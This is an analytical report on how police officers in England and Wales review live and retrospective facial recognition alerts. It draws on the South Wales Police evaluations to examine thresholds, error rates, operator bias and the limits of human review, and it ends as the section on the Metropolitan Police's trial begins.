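# How police officers review live and retrospective facial recognition matches

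## How a facial recognition alert reaches an officer

Police facial recognition software compares an unknown person's face with stored photographs of known people and finds the closest matches. Police use it in two main ways. In live facial recognition, the system compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people in real time, and officers nearby can stop anyone it flags. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator searches a database of photographs after the event, using a still image of an unknown person, often from a security camera. Every police force in England and Wales runs retrospective searches and at least 13 have used live facial recognition, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

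Both live and retrospective systems only suggest a match. A person then compares the two pictures and decides whether to act. In Britain, one reason for this step is that section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018 bars police from making a decision with serious effects on someone by automated processing alone, unless another law allows it. The Home Office also says the officer's check is a safeguard that makes arresting the wrong person "far less likely". That claim has to be tested against evidence, and whether it holds depends heavily on details of the process that differ between live and retrospective use.

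### Live: from watchlist to street stop

A live deployment starts with the watchlist, the set of photographs that the system will look for that day. A senior officer, normally a superintendent, authorises the deployment, and staff fill the list with people wanted by the police or courts and people whose movements a court has restricted. The lists at six London trials in 2018 and 2019 held between 306 and 2,401 entries, while the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives about 16,800 for deployments in January 2026.

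The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It does the same for every usable face that passes the camera, compares these templates with those from the photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold that the police choose, the system sends an alert. If not, it deletes the passer-by's face data at once. In *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, the BBC correspondent Sonja Jessup tried this herself after officers had added her photograph to the system. Before she reached the van, the officers' handsets bleeped and showed the two images with a score of 0.7, above the threshold of 0.64.

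A score is a point on one algorithm's own scale. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the two pictures show the same person, and the same number from another product may mean something quite different. Only testing can show what effect a threshold has. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one company's software on video from five deployments in London and Cardiff, where 401 volunteers had walked repeatedly through the crowd. Because the testers knew who the volunteers were, they could count the errors. At a threshold of 45 on this product's scale, the software recognised volunteers on the watchlist on 94% of their walks. At 63, it recognised them on 83%.

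To measure false alerts, the laboratory removed the volunteers' photographs from the list and ran the same video against about 180,000 custody photographs of other people. Over roughly 4,000 walks, the software produced 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45, seven at 55 and none at 63. False alerts also rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so at a threshold of 55 the laboratory expected one per 5,700 passes with a list of 18,000 and one per 57,000 with a list of 1,800. Whoever sets the threshold and the length of the list therefore also determines how many false alerts reach an officer.

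The next step is adjudication, the decision whether the match is credible enough to act on. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the national guidance for England and Wales, gives this decision to an engagement officer, supported by the operator who watches the system. They should allow for things that can make the software less accurate, such as glare or a person looking down. Earlier practice relied more on the operator. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes an operator in a control room who judged the match on the balance of probability and then radioed a description of the person to an intervention team on the street. In some later deployments, officers on the street could see the pictures themselves.

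The person keeps walking throughout this process. In *Key performance metrics* (2022), the College of Policing asks for alerts quick enough that officers can respond before the person has gone too far, and notes that the review takes further time.

If the officers find the person, they ask for a name and check it, usually against an identity document. In the London trials, they used a mobile fingerprint scanner when the person offered no document. Only this check produces a verified match, because the earlier steps only compare images. Under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), an alert alone cannot justify an arrest, a search or detention, and officers should first make further checks. The policy makes an exception when someone refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that action cannot wait. Not every alert that officers act on concerns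 an arrest. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes officers in Victoria, central London, who questioned a man briefly after an alert and let him go. Police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not a warrant.

### Retrospective: from probe image to arrest

A database search gives officers more time than a live alert because the person is not walking past them. It begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that may come from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* requires whoever requests the search to first record that less intrusive methods, such as asking local officers whether they know the face, have failed or would not work. A trained user then uploads the image and selects the face. The software compares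 it with the force's custody photographs and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity score.

Reviewing this list is quite different from checking a live alert on the street. A live system usually sends no alert, and any alert it sends shows one pair of faces. A database search can return the most similar faces whether or not the right person is among them. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) traces one such search through the court documents of Williams v. City of Detroit, a wrongful arrest case. Two algorithms searched about 49 million photographs and each returned 243 candidates. All 486 entries were there because they resembled the thief, and nearly all of them had to be wrong. The analyst chose the face in ninth place on one of the lists, an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. His current licence photograph was also in the database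 but appeared on neither list.

The Metropolitan Police tell users not to assume that a candidate is correct just because it ranks high. Users must write a report for each match they accept, naming the features they find similar (such as the shape of the nose or a scar) and confirming that they have considered image quality, lighting and the time between the photographs. Oddly, the policy says that users who are inclined to reject a match because of doubts about these factors should consider asking a colleague for a second opinion, but the same passage doesn't suggest this for users who are inclined to accept one.

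The report then goes to the detective in charge as an intelligence lead, with a standard warning in capitals that it is "NOT an expert facial comparison" and does not meet the legal requirements for identification evidence. The detective is supposed to look for corroboration in police records, other evidence in the case and local enquiries. But an officer may also consider whether the match helps to give reasonable grounds for suspicion, on which British police can arrest without a warrant. In the United States, a detective may put the photograph in a line-up for a witness and use the witness's choice to ask a judge for an arrest warrant. A line-up is a weaker check here than it looks, because the software picked the face for its resemblance to the culprit and the witness may pick it for the same reason.

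### How well people compare strangers' faces

Both routes depend on somebody deciding whether two photographs of a stranger show the same person. People are worse at this than at recognising faces they know, though most expect to be good at both. The usual explanation is experience. We have seen a friend's face in many lights and moods and at different ages, so we know how much it can vary and can recognise it in poor footage. With a stranger, the viewer may have only two pictures. If the jaw looks wider in one of them, the viewer cannot easily tell whether the lens caused the difference or the pictures show two people.

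Merino and colleagues compiled test results for untrained people. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 participants judged pairs of sharp, well-lit, front-facing photographs. When both photographs showed the same person, they came from the same session. Participants got 89.9% right, which is probably close to the upper limit. The Kent Face Matching Test paired a passport-style photograph with a student card photograph, taken almost nine months apart on average. Accuracy was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. In both tests, researchers chose the non-mated pairs (two different people) for their resemblance. This seems to reflect police work, since the software also returns only lookalikes. When Merino and colleagues shrank one of the photographs until the pupils were ten pixels apart, accuracy fell to 50.7%, but participants' confidence was still 77%.

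Trained facial examiners learn to distrust their overall impression of a face and compare its features one at a time. "Super-recognisers" have an exceptional natural ability with faces and don't need this method. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* that both groups match unfamiliar faces more accurately than other people, but that many organisations give the review to staff who have no formal training in comparing faces, or no time to do it feature by feature. Experts' accuracy also depends on image quality. In one experiment that Merino and colleagues summarise, forensic experts scored between 94% and 99% on the best images and between 45% and 54% on the worst.

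The phrase "trained operator", common in police documents, does not necessarily mean a trained facial examiner. At the British Transport Police, the software supplier provides the mandatory operator course, which covers how to use the software. The Metropolitan Police teaches its database users which facial features to compare, but according to the warning on their reports, this does not make them examiners.

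### Two error rates

Public arguments about live facial recognition often contrast two numbers that measure different things and can both be correct for the same deployment. One is the false alert rate, the number of people who are not on the watchlist but set off an alert, divided by everyone who passes the camera. The College of Policing says that it should be 0.1% or less in most settings. The other is the share of alerts that are false. Fussey and Murray describe a dispute over these measures in Britain. Campaigners compared alerts with confirmed identifications and said that 98% of police matches were wrong. Some evaluators of the technology wanted to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gives a far smaller figure.

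In an invented example, 100,000 faces pass a camera, and 20 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The software finds 80% of those 20 and gives a false alert for one in 10,000 of the other faces. A reviewer then accepts 90% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones, and officers stop everyone whose alert was accepted.

| Illustrative figures | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
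| Faces that pass | 20 | 99,980 |
| Alerts | 16 | about 10 |
| Alerts the reviewer accepts (stops) | about 14 | about 2 |
| Alerts the reviewer rejects | about 2 | about 8 |

The false alert rate is 0.01%, well within the guidance, but 38% of the alerts are false. After officers review the alerts, about 12% of the stops are of the wrong person.

If only two people on the watchlist walk past instead of 20, and nothing else changes, there are still about ten false alerts but fewer than two true ones, so 86% of alerts are false and more than half of the stops are wrong. If 20 walk past but the false alert rate rises to one in 1,000, the top of the College's range, the reviewer faces about 100 false alerts and, with the same skill, sends officers to 20 wrong people. A figure for wrong stops is therefore a poor guide to the quality of review unless the number and mix of alerts are known. The reviewer's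 skill can also vary, since Edakoth and colleagues found that people catch fewer of the false matches that survive a stricter threshold.

### When review changes an outcome

The reviewer in the example correctly rejected alerts for eight people who were not on the watchlist, but also wrongly rejected alerts for one or two who were. Any measure of review has to count both, because a reviewer who rejected every alert would prevent every wrong stop but also keep officers from using the alerts to find anyone on the watchlist.

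Evaluating the review of matches also requires estimating what would have happened without a rejection, because a rejection changes the outcome only if officers would otherwise have stopped or arrested the person. If the person had already disappeared into the crowd, it prevented nothing. On the street, officers also check the person's identity after an accepted match, so a correct rejection usually spares an innocent person a stop and some questions rather than an arrest. After a database search, a detective investigates the candidate and may rule out a wrong match within the hour, but may also detain the wrong person.

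The effect is hard to count because rejected alerts are almost never verified. An identity check shows whether an accepted match was correct, but when the reviewer rejects a match, nobody stops the person or learns who they were. For this reason, Fussey and Murray declined to call the rejected alerts in London false. Some rejections can safely be assumed correct, such as when the software has matched a man with a woman, but others cannot. At a deployment in Soho in December 2018, officers in the van were starting to think an alert was probably wrong because the two faces seemed to differ in age. A colleague had already stopped the person, and the identity check confirmed the match. If that officer had waited, the alert might well have been recorded as an error caught by review.

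Official statistics can hide this problem. The College of Policing counts an alert as a "false alert" when the operator judges it false from the pictures alone, and as a "confirmed false alert" only if officers have spoken to the person. The Metropolitan Police log helps by listing confirmed and unconfirmed alerts in separate columns. The British Transport Police calculate the false alert rate twice, before and after the operator has dismissed the alerts that look wrong. The gap between the two rates depends on the operator's own judgement of which alerts were wrong, so mistakenly rejecting a correct alert widens the gap and makes the review look more effective.

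Placing volunteers in the crowd could reveal wrongly rejected matches in live systems, since the volunteers' identities are known whatever the reviewer decides. The National Physical Laboratory used volunteers to test the software but did not evaluate the operator's decisions. Old alerts can seldom be re-examined, at least at the British Transport Police, where staff must normally delete the biometric data within 24 hours of a deployment. Wrong rejections are even harder to detect in database searches, because one search can leave hundreds of rejected candidates whom no detective will ever investigate. If the culprit was among them, the mistake comes to light only when other evidence leads to the same person.

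## South Wales Police's live trial, 2017–2018

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in the week of the June 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff. Researchers from Cardiff University sat with the operators that week and observed later deployments until March 2018. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) describes what they saw and counts the outcomes of the alerts. It was possibly the first large academic study of police using the technology in real conditions. The evaluation was independent, but South Wales Police paid for it because the Home Office had made an evaluation a condition of its grant to the force.

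The researchers spent about 37 hours watching live deployments, more than half of it in the week of the final. They also had the software's file of alerts and a logbook in which operators were supposed to write whether they thought each alert was correct. After the final, 31 of the 38 operators filled in a questionnaire.

A typical deployment had one or more vans, each with two cameras on the roof, two operators inside and an intervention team of about two officers nearby. An engineer from NEC, which supplied the software, trained the operators for around three hours, mostly on how to use it. A police briefing then covered how to make stops. Operators who joined after the final had no formal training, only brief instructions from a colleague who had used the system.

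### What changed after the final

The force replaced NEC's first algorithm with a newer one in autumn 2017. In the figures below, "judged true" means the operators thought the alert was correct.

| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Judged true | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, four days | Old | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) | 1 |
| Elvis festival, two days | Old | 0.60 | 18 | 11 (61%) | 1 |
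| Boxing match | Mostly old | 0.57 | 60 | 5 (8%) | 2 |
| Autumn rugby, four matches | New | 0.57 | 91 | 13 (14%) | 4 |
| Kasabian concert | New | Not stated | 7 | 3 (43%) | 1 |
| Six Nations rugby, three matches | New | 0.59 | 48 | 22 (46%) | 5 |

The old algorithm's alerts total 2,710, of which operators judged 94 true (3%), and there were four arrests. For the new one, Davies and colleagues give 146 alerts, 38 judged true (26%), and 14 arrests. These figures are only roughly comparable. Four of the 14 arrests came from two December operations whose alerts are not among the 146. (One table in the evaluation gives only two arrests for the Six Nations, but the text gives five, which matches the total of 14.) The old algorithm's total also includes 367 alerts at the final for police officers whose photographs the force had put on the watchlist as a test. The evaluators left such alerts out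 of the later counts.

Operators were clearly getting better alerts by 2018, partly because of the new algorithm. At the boxing match, the old and new algorithms ran on the same camera feeds, and the new one repeatedly raised alerts that the old one missed. But the share of alerts that operators accepted varied widely with either algorithm. Fussey, Davies and Innes report in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* that, with the new algorithm, operators accepted all six alerts at one concert and none of the five at another.

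The threshold probably had a large effect on the number of alerts. NEC had recommended 0.55 for the final, and more than 1,600 of the 2,632 alerts there scored 0.57 or less. With the same algorithm and crowd, a threshold of 0.58 would have given the operators about 60% fewer alerts. The force then tried 0.60, found that it produced very few alerts, and settled on values between 0.55 and 0.60. It is not known how many people on the watchlist the system missed because of each increase.

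The watchlist photographs improved too. For the final, they came from British, Spanish and Italian police, other European agencies, and in some cases social media or surveillance. People in them were squinting, smiling or tilting their heads. Fifteen people on the list accounted for more than a quarter of all the alerts, and 13 of them had photographs taken outside a custody suite. After the final, the force used only good custody photographs. This didn't entirely solve the problem. During the rugby matches, one woman's photograph, which had no obvious defect, set off ten alerts that operators judged false.

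Meanwhile, the force had cut the number of faces the software could analyse from 300 a second to 50, because the laptops could not handle the higher rate. The operators were also gaining experience. Davies and colleagues attribute the rise from 3% to 46% to the new algorithm and to operators' growing familiarity with the settings, but so much changed at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The rise also does not show that operators became better at comparing faces, since they were receiving better alerts.

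### How operators decided

When an alert sounded, the operators immediately looked at the two pictures, sometimes opened a wider view of the scene, and decided whether both pictures could show the same person. Then they looked out of the van. Sometimes one operator searched the crowd while the other described the person from the image on the screen.

Operators told the researchers that they compared the eyes, nose, mouth, jawline and hairline. They also found it useful to know what offence the person on the watchlist was wanted for. The offence is not evidence about whether two faces match, though it may be a sensible reason to check a doubtful alert if the wanted person is dangerous. A logbook entry of "true" doesn't show whether the operator recognised the face or acted because of the risk of missing someone.

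When two operators worked in a van, sometimes one made the decisions while the other contributed little. When police officers and civilian staff worked together, the staff often deferred to the officer, although the evaluation contains no evidence that officers were better at comparing faces. Operators did sometimes disagree, and Fussey and colleagues note that in Wales these disagreements did not always end in a decision to stop the person.

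Delays and faults in the equipment sometimes made the decision about a match irrelevant. At the final, one researcher recorded a lag of 90 seconds between the camera picking up a face and the alert reaching the operator. Someone walking at a normal pace would have gone more than 100 metres by then, and an operator called the tool "operationally useless". Lags of a second or two were more common, especially in dense crowds. Once, the screen froze while more alerts queued. Problems continued with the new algorithm, when the software stopped detecting faces for 15 to 20 minutes as the crowd left one of the Six Nations matches.

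Operators also needed officers to send, but intervention teams often left to deal with other incidents, and some sites had no team or had one whose location the operators did not know. At the boxing match, an operator wanted officers to stop a woman and check her identity, but no team was available. Officers in another van at the same event got out quickly, stopped the person and made an arrest. Even when a team was in place, operators struggled to say where in the crowd the person was because the cameras were zoomed in so closely on faces. Fussey and colleagues describe the confusion when a suspect on a bicycle, which was outside the picture, vanished surprisingly fast from Cardiff's main shopping street.

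Officers did not have to stop someone after accepting an alert. South Wales Police's *Freedom of Information Request 584/18* (2018) covers an arms fair in March 2018, one of the deployments later challenged in the Bridges court case. By the force's account, the system correctly identified one person, who was on the watchlist because of intelligence about the event. Police did not want to arrest that person, and nobody intervened.

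### Boredom and confidence

During the final, operators across the city received more than 650 alerts a day and accepted very few. The researchers saw operators become bored and frustrated with the stream of low-scoring alerts. The researchers also worried that long shifts spent looking at faces on a laptop in a confined space could leave people tired and "face blind". The evaluation did not test this concern, as it does not compare decisions made early and late in a shift. It also could not have shown whether tired operators made more mistakes, because hardly any identities were known.

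Morale improved when the higher threshold and the new algorithm reduced the number of alerts, and operators began to see clear similarities between the faces they were shown. But Fussey and colleagues describe an operator who came to trust the system less because his van was producing few correct alerts, even though operators elsewhere in the city centre had found and arrested several people that day. He seems to have judged the system by the run of alerts in his own van, which were a poor guide to whether the next one was correct.

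Questionnaire responses about the final were more positive than the observations. On a scale of one to five, 81% of respondents rated their experience at four or above, and all of them said they would feel confident or very confident using the system again. This was confidence in using the system, not in comparing faces. Only 23% of respondents had any experience of CCTV or surveillance, and the same share disagreed that the training had covered everything they needed. Operators did not always find out what had happened after a stop, so they had limited opportunity to learn how good their judgements were.

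### Similarity scores and operators' decisions

At the final, operators accepted too few alerts for the researchers to find a clear link between an alert's similarity score and the operator's decision. At the boxing match and both sets of rugby matches, operators judged alerts true more often when the score was higher. Davies and colleagues think this link grew stronger as the system improved.

Good judgement would produce this pattern because, if the software works at all, pairs of pictures with high scores more often show the same person. A skilled reviewer who never saw the scores would therefore still accept more of those pairs. Deference to the scores would also produce the pattern, and the operators could see them. Trainers had told operators to ignore the score and concentrate on the pictures, but Fussey and colleagues report that operators commonly read scores aloud, noting when they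 were particularly high, and that the scores regularly appeared to influence them.

Operators probably deferred to the score somewhat, but the Welsh data are not enough to measure how much. That would take an experiment in which the researchers knew who the people were, and some operators did not see the score or saw a different score for the same pair of faces. The pattern also depends on relatively few high-scoring alerts, since half of the autumn rugby alerts with a recorded decision scored 0.59.

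### The operators' verdicts as ground truth

Davies and colleagues state that they count an alert as a "true positive" if the operators judged it correct and as a "false positive" if they judged it incorrect. Under this definition, an operator's judgement can never count as a mistake. The 3% at the final and the 46% at the Six Nations are therefore the shares of alerts that operators accepted, and they do not measure how often the software or the operators were right.

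Operators' decisions can be partly checked for the Six Nations matches, because the force had introduced new logbooks with a column for the outcome. Of the 22 alerts that operators accepted, five led to a stop, a confirmed identity and an arrest. In seven, the intervention team stopped the person and concluded that it was someone else. The other ten had an unclear outcome or none recorded. So seven of the 12 accepted alerts with a clear outcome were wrong, and all seven still count as true positives in the 46% figure.

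These figures also set an upper limit of 76% on the share of false alerts that operators caught. Operators rejected another 22 alerts, and if all those rejections were correct, they caught 22 of at least 29 false alerts. The real share was lower if any rejection was a mistake or any of the ten unclear cases was a false alert. The numbers are small and the records are incomplete. South Wales Police counted 13 interventions at just two of the three matches, but the logbooks for all three record only 12 stops with clear outcomes.

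The force also said that nobody had been arrested after a false alert, and credited its emphasis on human judgement. That explanation combines two different checks, one by the operators and one by officers on the street. In the seven Six Nations cases, the operators had accepted the false alert and the officers found the error. According to the force, officers could often do this just by looking at the person or talking to them briefly. Operators told the researchers about one woman in her early twenties whom officers had stopped because of an alert for a woman of about 50. She was upset at the comparison.

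The evaluators had tried to get around the problem of unknown identities by having police officers on the watchlist, since the force could know when they were near the cameras. However, operators fell behind with the logging and recorded no decision for 157 of the 367 alerts for these officers at the final. Later, seven volunteers walked past the cameras more than 90 times during a rugby match. The software recognised them on 76% of the walks, or 81% if one unexpectedly poor test condition is left out. This tested only the software, because the researchers compared the volunteers' notes with the software's file and not with the operators' decisions. Cardiff University's *Evaluating the Use of Automated Facial Recognition Technology in Major Policing Operations* (2018) presented the 76% as the system's general success rate with persons of interest. BBC News' *Police facial recognition 'needs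 considerable investment'* correctly reported it as the result of the small trial.

The logbooks give no clear operator verdict for about a quarter of the alerts under each algorithm. The evaluation's summary nevertheless gives 2,755 "false positives" out of 2,900 alerts, which is possible only if it counts hundreds of alerts without a verdict as false. The force's own figures for the final show 173 true alerts out of 2,470, more than twice the 78 that the evaluators found in the logbooks.

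*From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (Yeung and Li, 2025) concludes that the trial could not produce reliable evidence of the software's accuracy, because officers could not find and stop everyone who set off an alert, and nobody could count the wanted people who walked past without setting one off. The paper's criticism is about the software, but it applies at least as strongly to the operators, because nobody checked the matches they rejected.

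### "Assisted" instead of "automated"

Davies and colleagues argue that police use of the technology should be called "assisted" facial recognition rather than the usual "automated", because human operators confirmed or refuted each match the algorithm suggested. The evaluators describe the system as a decision-support tool and contrast it with passport gates, where people look straight at a camera in controlled conditions and the algorithm works largely without human input. They also consider it too simple to ask whether the technology "works", because the results depend on how the software, the police organisation and the operators affect one another.

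This is a fair description of the Cardiff vans. Operators rejected most of the alerts at the final, so they were plainly not approving whatever the software sent them. But "assisted" only means that a person makes the last decision, so the word would also apply if an operator accepted every alert.

Fussey and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Cardiff evaluation, keep the term but give a less reassuring account of the assistance. They say officers traditionally form a suspicion by looking at someone, but with facial recognition the suspicion starts with the computer, and the officer becomes more of an intermediary who interprets it and acts on it. They also argue that the algorithm makes more of the decisions as the threshold rises, because it discards borderline cases before anyone sees them. If so, the higher thresholds that relieved the operators' boredom in Cardiff also left them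 fewer decisions to make.

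## South Wales Police's searches of custody photographs, 2017–2018

In July 2017, South Wales Police also began using NEC's software to search about 450,000 custody photographs for people whom cameras had recorded at crime scenes. The force called this "AFR Identify". Each search returned up to 200 candidates, which one operator compared with the probe image. Davies and colleagues covered AFR Identify in the same evaluation but observed it much less. One researcher visited the office three times, for eight hours in total.

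### From request to lead

The force gave the searches to its identification unit, the civilian staff who organised identity parades and viewings for witnesses. An NEC engineer spent about two hours teaching them to use the software, including how to flip an image and how to mark a candidate as a "maybe". The engineer told them to expect 100 candidates per search, but the real number was 200. The searches came on top of the unit's existing work, and one person handled them each day.

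Requests came from officers who had a picture of an unknown suspect. The operator copied the picture onto a USB stick and uploaded it to the one laptop that had the software. If the software found no face, changing the number of pixels it required between the eyes sometimes helped. The evaluation also says that operators could enhance images, but does not describe what they changed. The software then returned a list of candidates, and the operator compared candidates side by side with the probe image.

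Like the operators in the vans, they compared individual features, and they also looked for scars and tattoos. They also used their own background knowledge to recognise faces, so they may occasionally have known a candidate. An operator who was still unsure noted the record numbers of the possible matches, went back to an ordinary workstation and used the numbers to check location, previous offences and other details in police systems. The operator then completed the request form and returned it to the investigator, who received any match as an intelligence lead. In October 2017, operators said that a request typically took about an hour.

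### What police records add

A record of thefts near the scene may be a good reason to suspect someone, but it has no bearing on how alike two faces are. The same is true of the offence details that operators saw in the vans. If the operator uses the record to settle a doubtful comparison, the investigator receives a judgement that appears to rest only on the two faces but is partly based on the person's criminal record.

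The investigator may then count the record a second time. In an invented example, the operator thinks from the faces alone that a match is as likely as not. The candidate's record multiplies the odds that he is the thief by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and the operator reports a match. The investigator assumes the 80% is based on the faces alone, finds the same record, and multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, or 94%, without any new evidence.

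A candidate's criminal record is also weaker evidence of a correct match than it may seem. Theft accounted for 71% of all requests, and the candidates came from an archive of people police had already taken into custody, so many of the wrong candidates probably had records for theft too.

An experiment suggests that such details can change how similar two faces appear. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 148 members of the public a picture of a robber and three candidates, none of whom was the robber. They randomly assigned the candidates three descriptions, saying that one had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time, and one had served in the military. Participants rated the candidate with similar crimes as looking more like the robber than the one with military service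 (3.5 versus 3.1 on a seven-point scale). Of the 84 people who chose a candidate, 51% chose the one with similar crimes, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The participants were untrained, and the experiment does not show that the Welsh operators made such mistakes. But the operators consulted records when they were unsure, and Stewart and Kukucka cite research on fingerprints and bite marks in which irrelevant details influenced difficult comparisons more than easier ones.

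Checking records can still be useful, for example by showing that a candidate was in prison on the day of the crime. Location is less reliable. In September 2017, a detective was looking for a man who had committed eight burglaries in three days in one part of Cardiff. The unit returned a candidate the same day, and officers arrested him the next. He came from the Swansea area, so officers in Cardiff were less likely to know him. An operator who gave much weight to location might have passed him over. Police could have used DNA that the burglar left on a window to test the match without relying on anyone's judgement of a face. The DNA result would have taken three to four weeks, and the evaluation does not report it.

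One solution is to keep the two kinds of information apart. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe a fingerprint system that does not show examiners candidates' names or other irrelevant details. Examiners also finish analysing the crime scene mark before they see any candidate's print, so that they don't look for features they have already seen in the clearer print. A facial recognition unit could work the same way and leave the record checks to the detective.

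### Running the search again

Operators had little confidence in the old algorithm. Some matches had very low similarity scores, and one appeared 197th out of 200. So the operators started with a low threshold. When they found a possible match, they raised the threshold and searched again to see whether the same face came back. Several said they did this repeatedly and grew more confident each time the face reappeared.

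However, the repeated searches produced no new evidence. A threshold affects only which results the operator sees, not how the software compares two faces. Suppose a candidate scores 0.62 in a search with a threshold of 0.50. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.55 and then to 0.60, the candidate should return both times, because the same software comparing the same two pictures should still give a score of 0.62. At 0.65, the candidate should disappear. Anyone who read the score from the first search could have predicted all three results.

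If an operator repeated the search with a higher threshold, a lookalike with a score of 0.62 would return just as reliably as the real culprit with that score. The score may be useful evidence, but an operator who considers it when choosing a face, and then becomes more confident when the face returns, has counted it twice. Raising the threshold also removes other lookalikes from the list, which may make the remaining candidate seem more distinctive than he is.

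A second search, with another photograph of the suspect or with different software, could have provided some new evidence, although it might have repeated the first search's mistake. The unit did rerun some old cases on the new algorithm, but these were cases where the old algorithm had produced no match, so the reruns did not test the candidates whom operators had already accepted.

Operators changed this habit when the new algorithm arrived in late October 2017. They now expected to find strong matches straight away, so they started with a threshold of around 0.70 and lowered it gradually if they found nothing. This avoided the false confirmation, but if the culprit was not in the archive, each reduction in the threshold gave the operator more lookalikes to accept by mistake. An operator who wrongly accepted one lookalike in 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of making a mistake after ten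 candidates and about an 18% chance after 200.

### Accepted and rejected searches

The evaluation sorts the requests by outcome.

| Outcome of the request | Old algorithm, July–October 2017 | New algorithm, October 2017–March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepted a candidate | 107 | 333 |
| Operator rejected every candidate | 95 | 136 |
| Too poor to search, but circulated to officers | 337 | 916 |
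| Too poor to search or circulate | 73 | 128 |
| Total requests | 612 | 1,524 |

With both algorithms, about two thirds of the submitted pictures were too poor to search. Many were photographs that officers had taken of a CCTV screen with their phones, and the unit asked them to send copies of the original footage instead. Most of the unsearchable pictures still went out to officers, who might recognise someone they knew even in a bad image. Operators found the software unpredictable because it rejected some pictures they thought were good and accepted others they thought were too poor. Even when the software accepted a picture, therefore, a person might not be able to compare the face in it reliably.

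When a search was possible, the evaluation's counts show that operators accepted a candidate in 53% of cases with the old algorithm and 71% with the new one. The evaluation itself reports these shares as 51% and 73%. Its outcomes for the new algorithm also add up to 1,513, 11 fewer than the stated total. The missing cases do not explain the reported 73%, because accepting a candidate in all 11 would raise the share only to 72%.

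Davies and colleagues think the increase probably came from the better algorithm and better probe images. Operators' greater trust in the software could also have contributed, but the counts cannot show how much. Like the verdicts in the vans, the counts record what operators decided, not whether they were right. Operators accepted nobody in 231 of the 671 searches, so they were not simply picking someone from every list.

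### Candidates at the top of the list

From mid-February 2018, operators also recorded the list position of each candidate they accepted. The candidate was ranked first in 60% of cases and in the top ten in 90%. The evaluation does not give the number of cases. If the records ended on 19 March, like the other figures, and operators accepted candidates at the average rate for the new algorithm, there were only about 70.

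This pattern, like the link between scores and verdicts in the vans, has two possible explanations. If the culprit is in the archive and the probe image is clear, his photograph should usually receive one of the highest scores, and a careful operator would find it. But operators who favoured photographs at the top of the list would produce the same pattern, even if many of the people they chose were innocent. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

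The way operators searched would also have favoured high ranks. They began with a high threshold and extended the list only if they found nothing, so an operator who accepted a wrong candidate near the top might never have seen the right one further down. The old match in 197th place shows that at least one operator looked almost to the end of a list, but that operator was using software that operators trusted less.

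Davies and colleagues found the ranks "rather promising" because people had worried that operators would tire while looking through 200 faces. They suggest that an operator short of time could find a possible match among the first ten faces 90% of the time. That applies only to matches operators would accept. If tired operators had been overlooking culprits in the lower ranks, those culprits would not appear in the figures. A shorter list would give operators fewer chances to accept the wrong person, but nobody can tell from these data how many culprits it would miss.

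Case outcomes would help to separate the two explanations. If investigators had confirmed nearly all the first-ranked candidates with evidence such as DNA or fingerprints, the software's accuracy would explain much of the pattern. If they had ruled out many, operators had probably been too ready to accept the top face. But the unit did not record outcomes and did not always hear what became of its matches.

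By April 2018, more than 100 people had been charged after these searches. Another passage in the evaluation reports 675 possible matches by May, more than 350 of which had led to "charging decisions", a term that can include decisions not to charge. *How facial recognition technology aids police* (Davies, Dawson and Innes, 2018) says only that the technology assisted more than 100 arrests and charges "at least in part". None of these figures gives an accuracy rate, because an investigation can fail for lack of other evidence even when the match is correct, and a charge does not prove that the match was correct.

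The lack of feedback also made it harder for operators to improve. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* found that passport officers with more years in the job were no more accurate at comparing unfamiliar faces, and suggests this was partly because they rarely learned whether they had been right. But experiments with fake identity documents in *You shall not pass* found that feedback helped only in some circumstances. In South Wales, feedback would also have covered only the candidates whom operators accepted.

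Identity parades, which the same unit organised, partly solve this problem. Most people in a parade are volunteers whom police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them has made a mistake. Everyone on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so police cannot tell from the choice alone that it is wrong. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding lookalikes who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had died before it, so that police could detect at least some mistakes.

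After a violent offence at a nightclub in late 2017, the unit identified a suspect from CCTV, and police obtained a warrant for his arrest. In February 2018, the live system picked him out on Cardiff's main shopping street, and officers arrested him. This live match did not confirm that he was the man in the nightclub footage, because the system had compared the man on the street with his photograph on the watchlist.

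## The Metropolitan Police's live trial, 2018–2019

In London, researchers could compare an operator's judgement with the person's real identity for everyone officers stopped, which the Cardiff researchers could seldom do. The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition at ten deployments between August 2016 and February 2019. Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, studied the last six: two at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, two in Soho and two in Romford.

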